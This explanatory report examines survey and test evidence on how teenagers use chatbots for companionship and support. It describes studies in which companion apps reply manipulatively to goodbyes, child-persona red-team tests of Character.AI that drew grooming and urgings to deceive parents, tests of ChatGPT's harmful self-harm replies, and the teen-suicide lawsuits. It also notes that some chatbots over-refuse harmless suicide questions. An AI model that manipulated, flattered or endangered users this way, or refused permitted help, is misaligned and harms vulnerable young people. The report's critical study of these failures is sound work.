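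The study also helps show which chatbots teenagers turn to for personal matters, a question that Hinduja and Patchin's published results leave open. Companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI had high rates of romantic and sexual role-play, but many teenagers also used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for companionship. More than 450 of the 852 users who had friend-like conversations used ChatGPT for that purpose, as did more than 250 of the 417 who sought support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness and more than 100 of the 497 who engaged in romantic role-play.

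### Records and questionnaires

Keystrokes show what someone typed, on which app and how often, without relying on their memory or willingness to admit it. A teenager might not remember how many evenings they spent in a role-play, or might not want to tell a researcher that it was sexual. A questionnaire also covers only what researchers thought to ask about, whereas violence became a theme in the keystroke study because the researchers kept coming across it.

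The records don't show why someone typed a message or what it meant to them. A lonely boy might find comfort in an adventure story with a friendly character, but the model would label this as role-play, and researchers could learn that it comforted him only by asking him. Maheux and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the low rate of support-seeking. Estimating how common something is among all teenagers also requires a survey that includes those who don't use chatbots.

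The keystroke sample is also unusual. All the children had parents who paid for monitoring, and the researchers know nothing else about them except their age. Children who wanted privacy could switch off the keyboard or use another device, so Maheux and colleagues think the data probably understate risky conversations. That is plausible for the number of children who have them, but less clear for the share of days with such conversations, because the app also missed chatbots opened in a web browser, where many pupils presumably do their homework. It also missed voice conversations and the bots inside Snapchat and Facebook.

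Even so, the records are a useful check on the surveys. Romantic role-play appeared for 14.8% of users and sexual role-play for 16.2%. The two often appeared together, so fewer than 31% of users had done either, compared with the 35% of Hinduja and Patchin's users who reported romantic companionship. The difference is partly because the survey counted anything a teenager had ever done, while the app recorded most users on only a few days.

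Pew's results are much closer to the records. Among the chatbot users Pew surveyed, 25% had used chatbots for casual conversation, and 25.3% of the keystroke sample had friend-like conversations. For emotional support, Pew's figure is 19%, and the figure from the records is between 12% and 21%, depending on how many people sought both kinds of support. Some of this agreement is luck, given how different the samples and periods were. Hinduja and Patchin's figures for friendship and emotional support are more than twice as high as those from Pew or the records.

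### Why figures for emotional support run from 12% to 49%

Several other surveys have asked about emotional support. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites one by the Rithm Project, in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. Another, by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, a mental health organization, found that 12% of all the 13- to 24-year-olds surveyed had used generative AI for their mental health, according to the foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care*. Hopelab gives about the same figure, but as a share of those with mental health struggles.

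The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports the highest figure, with more than half of middle and high school students using AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. The table uses the same denominator for these results where the published figures make that possible.

| Source | What it counted | Published figure | Share of all teenagers | Share of users |
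|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation | use when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | over 50% of students | over 50% | over 55% |
| Hinduja and Patchin | emotional or mental health support | 49.2% of users | 30% | 49% |
| Rithm Project | personal and relational support | 18% of teenagers | 18% | – |
| McBain and colleagues | advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% at ages 12–21 | about 16% at ages 12–17 | – |
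| McClain and colleagues | emotional support or advice | 12% of teenagers | 12% | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | emotional or mental health support from companions | 12% of teenagers | 12% | 17% of companion users |
| Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation | generative AI for mental health | 12% at ages 13–24 | – | – |
| Maheux and colleagues | messages seeking emotional support | 12.4% and 8.2% of users, by type | – | 12% to 21% |

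Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers, while Hinduja and Patchin's 49.2% is a share of chatbot users. This difference accounts for about half of the gap, which shrinks from 37 percentage points to 18 when both figures are shares of all teenagers.

Question wording explains some of the remaining variation. NPR interviewed a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine. He used AI when he was stressed, so he would count in the Jed Foundation's survey and probably in RAND's, but he might not say that he had gone to a chatbot for emotional support. Similarly, in Common Sense Media's survey, 12% of all teenagers said that emotional or mental health support described their use of AI companions, but 33% of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers, had at some point discussed something important with a companion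 instead of a person.

Hinduja and Patchin's figure is 30% of all teenagers and Common Sense Media's is 12%, a gap that wording does not easily explain. Both surveys used the phrase "emotional or mental health support" and covered the same ages, probably in the same spring. Common Sense Media asked how teenagers use companions now, which could have lowered its figure. But a few months later Pew asked about chatbots in general, and whether teenagers had *ever* used them for emotional support or advice, and it also got 12%.

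The surveys agree much better on entertainment, which was reported by 51% of all teenagers in Hinduja and Patchin's survey and 47% in Pew's. Hinduja and Patchin's figure for support is about two and a half times Pew's, and their figure for romance is about two and a half times Common Sense Media's. If some respondents said yes to every reason, that would produce this pattern, because it would inflate the rarer answers most. A sample that happened to include more teenagers with close ties to chatbots could also produce it. The other surveys that asked teenagers about support or advice found shares of 12% to 18%, which makes Hinduja and Patchin's 30% look too high.

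## Manipulation and pressure by chatbots

Seven of the 13 bad experiences in Hinduja and Patchin's survey concern a chatbot's honesty, its influence over the user or the user's privacy. Four have published figures: 32.3% of users reported uncomfortable requests for personal information, 23.1% felt manipulated or pressured, 17.1% reported false information and 12.1% reported dishonesty. Florida Atlantic University mentions the other three without figures: pressure to reveal secrets, a feeling of being monitored, and inappropriate conversations.

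The differences between the percentages show that teenagers did not treat these items as interchangeable. At least 11% of users felt manipulated or pressured without reporting dishonesty (23.1% minus the 12.1% who found a chatbot dishonest). That is nearly half of those who felt manipulated or pressured, so for many teenagers the experience had little to do with lying. At least 29% of those who received false information did not report dishonesty, presumably because they thought the chatbot had made a mistake.

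The item about personal information measures only discomfort, so it doesn't show whether the question was improper or whether the teenager answered it. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked children what they had shared. In its survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026, published in *Talking to machines*, 32% of those who had used an AI assistant or companion had given it personal or potentially sensitive information. The match with the US survey's 32.3% is a coincidence, since children can volunteer a secret or refuse to answer a question. eSafety also found that 20% of users had had a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. This is less than half of Hinduja and Patchin's 47.1%, though the two surveys probably asked about different things.

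### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers generally place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what distinguishes it. Some think it bypasses a person's reasoning. Others, including the American philosopher Robert Noggle, see it as a kind of trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A third group also counts pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, as manipulation.

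The trickery account defines a message as manipulative if it steers someone towards a choice by making them believe, want or feel something that the situation doesn't justify. This account is the most useful here because it separates manipulation from things a questionnaire can easily mix up with it.

Persuasion uses reasons, or feelings that fit the facts. Telling a boy that his mother is waiting may make him feel guilty, but if she really is waiting, nobody has tricked him. Pressure makes refusing unpleasant and can be completely open, as when a chatbot asks for the same secret five times. Flattery is exaggerated praise, which becomes manipulative when it is used to get something. A factual error produces a false belief without steering anyone towards a particular choice.

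Many philosophers also think manipulation requires an intention, which a chatbot may not have. They could still say that the company or the character's writer is manipulating the user. This makes little difference to a teenager who feels guilty about logging off, so this section applies the definition to how a message works, whatever produced it.

If a girl types that she has to go and her AI companion replies that it needs her and begs her to stay, the reply is manipulative. It invites her to feel guilty about abandoning someone who would suffer, though she has no good reason to think the program will. She could truthfully report having felt manipulated if she felt that guilt or recognized the tactic, but probably not if she found the reply funny and closed the app.

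A chatbot that asks for a user's birthday just to check their age is not manipulating them, but a teenager who disliked the question could truthfully report an uncomfortable request for personal information. The request would become manipulative if the chatbot added that real friends tell each other everything.

When a boy asks a chatbot to play a villain and the villain threatens to throw him to the sharks, the threat is aimed at the hero he is playing, and the fear is part of the fun. If he then says he has to do his homework and the villain threatens him for leaving, the threat is aimed at his real decision. *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026), an article from the online-safety education site Children of the Digital Age, makes a similar distinction between a character who is sad in a story and one who directs that sadness at a child trying to leave.

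The last example is a chatbot that tells a boy he won a swimming championship he never entered. He could report this as false information about himself, but a chatbot can also use an invented fact to manipulate someone. In a test described below, a Doctor Who chatbot told a researcher posing as a 14-year-old that the two had once been in love and that the teenager had forgotten it. The chatbot then used this invented past to begin a romantic scene.

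Of the four examples in their simplest form, only the plea is manipulation. However, the survey item covers feeling manipulated *or pressured*, so a teenager whom a chatbot had openly nagged could truthfully say yes. Teenagers can also report only what they notice, so successful manipulation may go unreported.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The most direct evidence comes from a study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded when a user wanted to leave. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app.

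Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation. The most common kind, found in about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. About 13% of the manipulative replies described restraining the user or refusing to let them go.

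| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | yes | yes |
| Talkie | 57% | yes | yes |
| Replika | 31% | no | yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | no | yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | yes | yes |
| Flourish | 0% | no | no |

The average was 37.4% for the first five apps and 31% with the wellness app Flourish included. None of the farewells came from human users, although the abstract calls them "1,200 real farewells".

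The researchers chose the opening instructions, the goodbyes and the definition of manipulation, and each choice could affect the result. They counted any emotional appeal that tried to override a user's wish to leave, even if the emotion was reasonable. "You're leaving already?" can be a guilt trip or ordinary politeness. The two raters' almost perfect agreement shows only that they applied the same standard. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from popular characters, so some of the possessive replies may have come from characters that people had chosen for being possessive.

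In three sets of conversations that the researchers examined separately, only 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye. At the lowest rate, a manipulative reply would appear in about 4% of conversations with the five apps (0.115 × 0.374). But someone who had 20 such conversations would have about a 58% chance of seeing at least one, assuming the conversations were independent. So it would be unsurprising if 23.1% of regular companion users had felt manipulated or pressured. The figure is harder to explain for teenagers who mostly use ChatGPT, because the researchers deliberately left general assistants out of their study.

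### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues also tested in experiments whether these replies work. In the first, 1,161 adults talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes. They then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them based on the apps' messages. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

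| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further time | Wish to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

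The hint produced nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply ("up to 14×" in the abstract). The ratio is large because so few people wrote anything after the neutral reply. People who received the hint sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer, mainly out of curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

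Begging, the clearest case of manipulation, was the least effective of the five tactics and among the most disliked. Guilt did not explain any of the extra messages. The researchers had half expected this, because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they have just met. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months might react differently, but the experiments with Jessie did not test long attachments. According to Children of the Digital Age, De Freitas has since proposed that people can become attached to a companion because they believe it needs them.

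Sending another message doesn't always mean the tactic worked. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people answered one of the five manipulative replies. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were being polite. Someone who writes "You take care of yourself too" before leaving may have stayed only a few seconds longer.

The comparison with the neutral reply also has a weakness, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user needed any more help, might also have produced extra messages, but the experiment did not include one. Participants also said goodbye when instructed to, not when they chose to leave. All of them were adults, with an average age in the forties, and De Freitas and colleagues list teenagers as a subject for future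 research.

The results help explain why a survey might miss some manipulation. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing manipulation that works through curiosity. The later experiment partly contradicts this, because participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply. But they were answering questions about a single message, unlike a teenager in the middle of a conversation.

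Chat logs provide similar evidence. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, compared 344 chat logs with Reddit discussions and databases of reported AI incidents. They found chatbots exploiting young people's developmental vulnerabilities in the logs but not in the other sources. The logs came from 11 people, some of whom may have been young adults, so they can't show how common this is.

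### The test of Character.AI with children's accounts

In 2025, two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI. Adult researchers created accounts and posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15, each with interests and troubles. Emma, for example, was a lonely 13-year-old Star Wars fan with depression, and Amir was a 14-year-old who had moved to a new state and couldn't make friends. The researchers picked ten chatbots that might appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and told each chatbot the child's age.

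ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* tested 50 chatbots by talking to each for 15 minutes. It dropped the 24 that mostly gave perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the rest. In about 50 hours of conversation, it logged 669 harmful replies. Of these, it classed 173, or one every 17 minutes, as "emotional manipulation and addiction". The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296.

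The manipulation category included claims to be a real person, expressions of hurt at being apart, requests for more time together, encouragement to lie to parents, and attempts to undermine trust in family or friends. For instance, a chatbot playing the football player Patrick Mahomes insisted that it was the real Mahomes when a researcher posing as a 15-year-old said that his mother thought it was AI. Such a claim is manipulative if it makes a child stay longer or confide more. But the category also included "mimicking human connection", which describes nearly everything a companion app does. The published total of 173 replies isn't broken down by type, so it is unclear how many would meet the definition above.

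The researchers' messages strongly influenced what they found. They sometimes raised sensitive topics to see how a chatbot would respond, and in some examples they led the conversation. Amir told a chatbot playing the superhero Gwen Stacy that he had been lonely without her, and asked whether she had been lonely too. Amir was also the one who suggested sneaking his phone into school so that they could talk at lunch. The chatbot responded by offering to help him hide it, which was a bad reply to give a child. Real teenagers might say the same things, but the test can't show how many do.

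When researchers took a break, many of the chatbots also sent unprompted notifications urging them to come back. One, playing an adult stepsister, told Amir she was growing impatient. The adult researchers all said they felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended.

Dropping the less talkative chatbots probably raised the number of harmful replies per hour. ParentsTogether Action doesn't report the total number of replies, or whether two people classified them independently. The researchers didn't compare Character.AI with another app or with adult accounts. Both groups want the app limited to adults, which is a reason to check their judgments, and they published the full transcripts so that others can. The test shows that a child's account could get such replies from popular characters in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary teenagers got them.

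### How a program without motives comes to plead

In many stories, characters respond to a goodbye with a plea to stay, so a language model trained on those stories can write such a plea without wanting company. Several things after this initial training can make pleas and similar replies more common or more effective.

Companies usually train their models further on human approval. People compare pairs of replies, a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the company adjusts the model to produce more replies of that kind. If people prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter them. Researchers call this sycophancy, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it. But training on approval does not easily explain begging, since adults in the team's own experiments disliked it. Such training would more easily preserve the hint, which bothered people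 no more than a neutral reply did.

Another possible cause is that companies design chatbots to keep users talking. Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so companies gain when people stay longer. A company could instruct its chatbot to prolong conversations, or train it on replies that have done so. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology whom Karpas interviewed, calls a design a dark pattern when it nudges users to act in ways that put the company's interest first.

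The goodbye study offers some support for this explanation. Flourish, which sold nothing extra and belongs to a company with a legally stated public purpose, produced no manipulative replies. But it is only one app, and the other five don't fit the pattern well. Chai carried advertising but had a much lower rate of manipulative replies than Replika, which had no advertising. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. The notifications from Character.AI are clearer evidence, since an app has to be built to send them.

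Many of the replies may result from how the characters are written. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes companions as using ready-made or user-written personas that tend to be highly affirming. On Character.AI, anyone could write and publish a character description, and when the ParentsTogether researchers did so, their chatbot went live at once with no apparent safety review. The stepsister character was described as so loving that she would glue the user to her ceiling if she could. A model that plays her well will be clingy, so its impatient messages to Amir fit the character.

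Memory lets a chatbot make its appeals personal. According to eSafety, companions remember details and can seem caring or intimate. A character that asks about yesterday's chemistry test may comfort some teenagers but make others feel monitored. In the ParentsTogether test, a homework chatbot notified Amir that it would send him jokes tied to their recent conversations. Chatbots can also be manipulative without remembering earlier conversations. In the goodbye study, which used new accounts or fresh conversations, the apps produced manipulative replies after only four exchanges. None of these studies tested whether remembering a user makes such replies more effective.

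### Why a human-like style matters

A plea is more persuasive if it seems to come from a person. Luria told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot but respond to it socially anyway. The polite goodbyes to Jessie are an example.

The best evidence about young people comes from a December 2025 experiment. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each recruited with a parent, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings and talked about what students in general experience. In both, it encouraged the student to speak to the group.

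Of the 253 young people who chose a style or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% preferred the other one. Another 27 wanted to talk to neither and four were unsure, so about 60% of all the young people surveyed chose the relational style. Parents were more divided, with 53.4% preferring the relational chatbot and 28.8% the other.

The young people rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), felt emotionally closer to it (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). On average, those who preferred it had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the other style, though the study can't show which came first.

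Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed equally helpful, which would mean that a chatbot can stop claiming to care without seeming less helpful. But the relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the other 3.88. That gap is larger than the one for trust, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study may have had too few participants to confirm a real difference.

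The two conversations also differed in content as well as style. GPT-4.5 wrote both from the researchers' instructions and gave the student different lines in each. In the relational version, the student thanks the chatbot and the chatbot calls them brave. In the other, the student worries about seeming annoying and learns that many students have the same worry. Young people may have preferred the relational version for its praise or its happier student rather than for the chatbot's claim to care.

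The participants read these conversations and did not take part in them. Neither chatbot tried to keep the student talking or to obtain a secret, so the experiment did not measure manipulation. But the results suggest that training a model on young people's approval could teach it to say it cares, if most of them choose the chatbot that does. They would then already trust the model if it later pleaded with them to stay.

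## Chatbots that encourage dangerous acts, self-harm or suicide

Four other items in Hinduja and Patchin's survey concern danger outside the conversation. Among users, 18.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged unethical or illegal acts, 15.2% that one had encouraged risky behavior, 14.7% that they had been exposed to self-harm messages, and 13.0% that they had been exposed to suicidal messages. If these are percentages of the survey's roughly 2,087 users, they represent about 390, 317, 307 and 271 teenagers. Some teenagers surely belong to several of these groups, so the share of users who reported at least one of the four could be from 18.7% to 47.1%, the share who reported any bad experience.

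### What the four items could include

A chatbot encourages a dangerous act when it urges a teenager to do it or presents it as a good idea. It can also give information that would help someone carry out the act, either in a neutral tone or with a warning. It can fail to discourage the act, for instance by offering sympathy without objecting to the teenager's plan. Or it can mention the act in a crisis warning, such as one that gives the number for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which Americans can call or text at any hour.

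Published accounts of the survey differ in their wording. Florida Atlantic University uses "encouraged" for all four items. Gallagher refers to messages "promoting" self-harm or suicide, while the abstract mentions only exposure to such messages.

| What the chatbot did | Would "encouraged" or "promoting" cover it? | Would "exposure to" self-harm or suicidal messages cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Urged the act | yes | yes |
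| Supplied information about it | perhaps, if the teenager took the help as approval | yes |
| Failed to discourage it | perhaps, if the teenager took silence as approval | perhaps |
| Gave a crisis warning | no | yes, if taken literally |

So a chatbot that responded well could have added to the 13.0%. If the question asked only about exposure, a boy who typed that he couldn't go on and received a hotline number might report having seen a message about suicide.

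The other two items use a clearer verb but describe the act vaguely. "Unethical or illegal" could mean copying an essay or attacking someone. The act might also be fictional, since violent role-play was common in the keystroke records.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot or the teenager raised the subject. Gallagher first gives 18.7% as the share of users whom a chatbot encouraged to do something unethical or illegal, then uses the same figure for teenagers who sought out such content by getting past safety filters.

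### Companions and assistants in an emergency

In 2025, several teams posed as teenagers in danger to see how chatbots would respond. If the survey took place in May of that year, the teams tested roughly the same chatbots its respondents knew. Companies have since replaced most of those models.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three situations adapted from medical teaching cases: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The researcher tried each situation once with each chatbot, for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

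| Pediatricians' judgment | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The ratings measured how well the chatbots helped and had no category for encouraging a dangerous act. The 78% of companion conversations that fell short therefore include those with weak or confused replies as well as any that made things worse.

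Alison Giovanelli, a clinical psychologist quoted in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, said that chatbots "just perform very, very poorly" with adolescents in crisis. That is a fair description of the companions but not of the assistants. The overall figure of 46.7% appropriate conversations is also a poor guide to what a typical teenager would encounter, because it weights every chatbot equally even though the median assistant had about 152 million visits a month and the median companion 1.8 million.

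Nine of the 15 companions officially required users to be at least 18. Only seven of the 15 had a content policy on self-harm, compared with all ten assistants. Brewster and colleagues compare the two types of chatbot but don't give results for individual models. They held only one conversation per situation, so they also couldn't measure how much a chatbot's replies vary between attempts.

### The 44% and the 53% for ChatGPT

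The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of online platforms, tested ChatGPT in July 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. *Fake Friend* (2025), the center's report, found that 638 of 1,200 replies were harmful, or 53%. The share was 44% (176 of 400) for prompts about suicide and self-harm, 66% for eating disorders and 50% for substance abuse. News stories and research papers give the share of harmful replies as either 44% or "more than half". Both figures are correct, but the first covers only suicide and self-harm, while the second covers all three subjects.

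The test had two stages. In the first, researchers created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. They chatted as each teenager for up to two hours, using 20 prepared prompts and following up on ChatGPT's suggestions. In the second, they sent all 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, which lets other programs use the model. Both percentages come from the second stage, so they do not describe replies to a child's account.

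*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), applies the 44% figure to the invented 13-year-old. In the account conversations, however, 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) led to a harmful reply, though the researchers sometimes persisted after a refusal. Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful reply in 20 attempts.

Of ChatGPT's 720 replies to those 36 prompts, 638 (89%) were harmful, while none of its 480 replies to the other 24 were. The 53% figure therefore depends heavily on which prompts the Center chose, since including more like those 24 would have lowered it without any change to ChatGPT.

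In its subtitle, the Center accuses ChatGPT of "encouraging dangerous behavior", but the researchers labeled a reply harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behavior. That includes replies that supplied information, which many of the prompts asked for. According to PBS, ChatGPT also frequently shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline. Of the 638 harmful replies, 297 suggested a way to continue the conversation, which is the closest the counts come to measuring encouragement, but only some of those suggestions led further into a harmful topic.

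The Center repeated the exercise after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Futurism reports that 63 of 120 replies from GPT-5 were harmful (53%), compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o (43%). The similarity to the earlier 53% and 44% is a coincidence. The Center presented the result as a decline in safety, but if the two models were equally likely to give a harmful reply, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

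OpenAI objected that the Center had used the API, which lacks some of the app's safeguards, and had not tested improvements from early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory replies to people in distress fell by 65% to 80%, by the company's own measure.

### Plain statements and indirect ones

Chatbots were already much better in 2025 at recognizing explicit statements about suicide than hints. Ryan McBain, who also worked on RAND's surveys, led a study that asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide at different levels of risk. In Macau Daily Times' *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response*, McBain says he was "relatively pleasantly surprised" that all three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions. Their replies varied more on high-risk questions that were slightly less direct. ChatGPT consistently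 answered some that McBain thought it should have treated as a warning sign, while Gemini answered the fewest.

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta AI with Llama 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used teen accounts for all but Claude, which is for adults only. They sent single explicit messages and also held longer conversations in which an invented teenager's symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots often responded suitably to the explicit messages but did much worse in the long conversations, where they missed signs of self-harm, eating disorders and psychosis, or settled on a physical explanation and pursued it.

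Common Sense Media attributes this partly to chatbots processing each message somewhat independently. That can't be the whole explanation, because a language model normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message. It may receive all the warning signs and still give them too little weight. For example, a girl might mention that she has stopped sleeping, then that she has given away her guitar, and then ask for help with a goodbye card. Each message is ordinary on its own, so a chatbot that gives most weight to the latest request will help with the card.

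According to Zuromski and colleagues, companion chatbots struggled to avoid harmful replies even when the invented teenager spoke plainly. Common Sense Media and Stanford had run separate tests of companions earlier in 2025, and CSBA's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors* reports that they concluded such chatbots could increase the risk of self-harm.

Zuromski and colleagues also describe a study that comes closer to measuring encouragement. Researchers posing as teenagers proposed bad ideas to several chatbots, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. One fictional girl used a euphemism for wanting to die, about joining her AI friends, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Those chatbots probably didn't recognize the euphemism, but a teenager could still truthfully report such a reply as encouragement.

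### Retests in 2026

Newer tests show clear improvement in how leading models respond to explicit danger. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The tests covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

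Transluce also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge someone to seek support and then provide the note. This is an improvement on older models, which more often provided it without expressing concern. But because a harmful reply can also include a hotline number, counting those numbers is a poor way to measure safety.

Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make the simulated users realistic, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from their users' chats. Drawing on real chats is an advantage over using prompts that researchers invent. But Transluce did not set out to imitate teenagers, and progress in leading models may not extend to the companion apps that did so badly in 2025.

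For other tests in 2026, the company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar gap, with models generally handling explicit risk better than less clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies. All the models did worse with eating disorders, where a dangerous habit can be mistaken for dieting or fitness.

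Explicit encouragement has not disappeared altogether. Researchers led by Luke Nicholls at the City University of New York invented a user named Lee, whose delusions grew over 116 turns. When Lee described suicide as a kind of transcendence, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, responded with such enthusiastic praise that the researchers called it "advocacy", according to IBTimes UK. The conversation was long and unusual, so the test does not show how often ordinary users receive such replies.

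In their August 2026 review, Zuromski and colleagues conclude that chatbots have become better at responding to direct statements about suicide but still do much worse when someone reveals risk indirectly, ambiguously or gradually. They consider this a particular problem for teenagers, who often talk about suicide in those ways. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect messages at least 20% of the time. The reviewers also found that some chatbots refuse to answer harmless questions about suicide, which could leave a worried friend without useful information.

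Researchers disagree about how reliably chatbots refer people to help. The review reports that most chatbots gave crisis resources in tests designed around teenagers, but *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes newer research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to offer resources. Even a referral may accomplish little. In a small number of interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none had called a crisis line after a chatbot suggested it, and some had found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues all work for Crisis Text Line, which provides human counselors by text message, so they have both expertise and a stake in this question.

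### The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleges that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* drew Setzer into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company released a dangerous product without adequate protection for children.

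Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and Google denied any part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not produce a verdict on what caused Setzer's death.

Gizmodo reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, Mello-Klein summarizes their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling his parents.

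OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it argued that he had been at risk before he began using the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Transluce later found that a chatbot can recommend a hotline and give dangerous help in the same conversation, so that last claim and the parents' allegations could both be true. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI, Google and others still faced lawsuits over users who had killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems.

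Zuromski and colleagues state as fact what the chatbots did in both cases. They cite an NPR story about the parents and the website of the foundation named after Raine, so these accounts come largely from the families' side.

### What each source shows about frequency

A lawsuit can make public a long record of one teenager's conversations with a chatbot. The record can establish that the chatbot gave a certain reply, sometimes repeatedly. But these conversations became public because a teenager died, so they can't show how often other teenagers receive similar replies, or how many discussed suicide with a chatbot and found help.

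A test measures how often a chatbot fails when it receives particular messages. To estimate how many teenagers these failures affect, researchers would also need to know how many send such messages, how they word them and which chatbots they use. For example, suppose a chatbot gave a harmful reply to 44% of the teenagers who asked it about suicide. That would be 4.4% of its teenage users if one in ten asked, and 0.44% if one in a hundred did.

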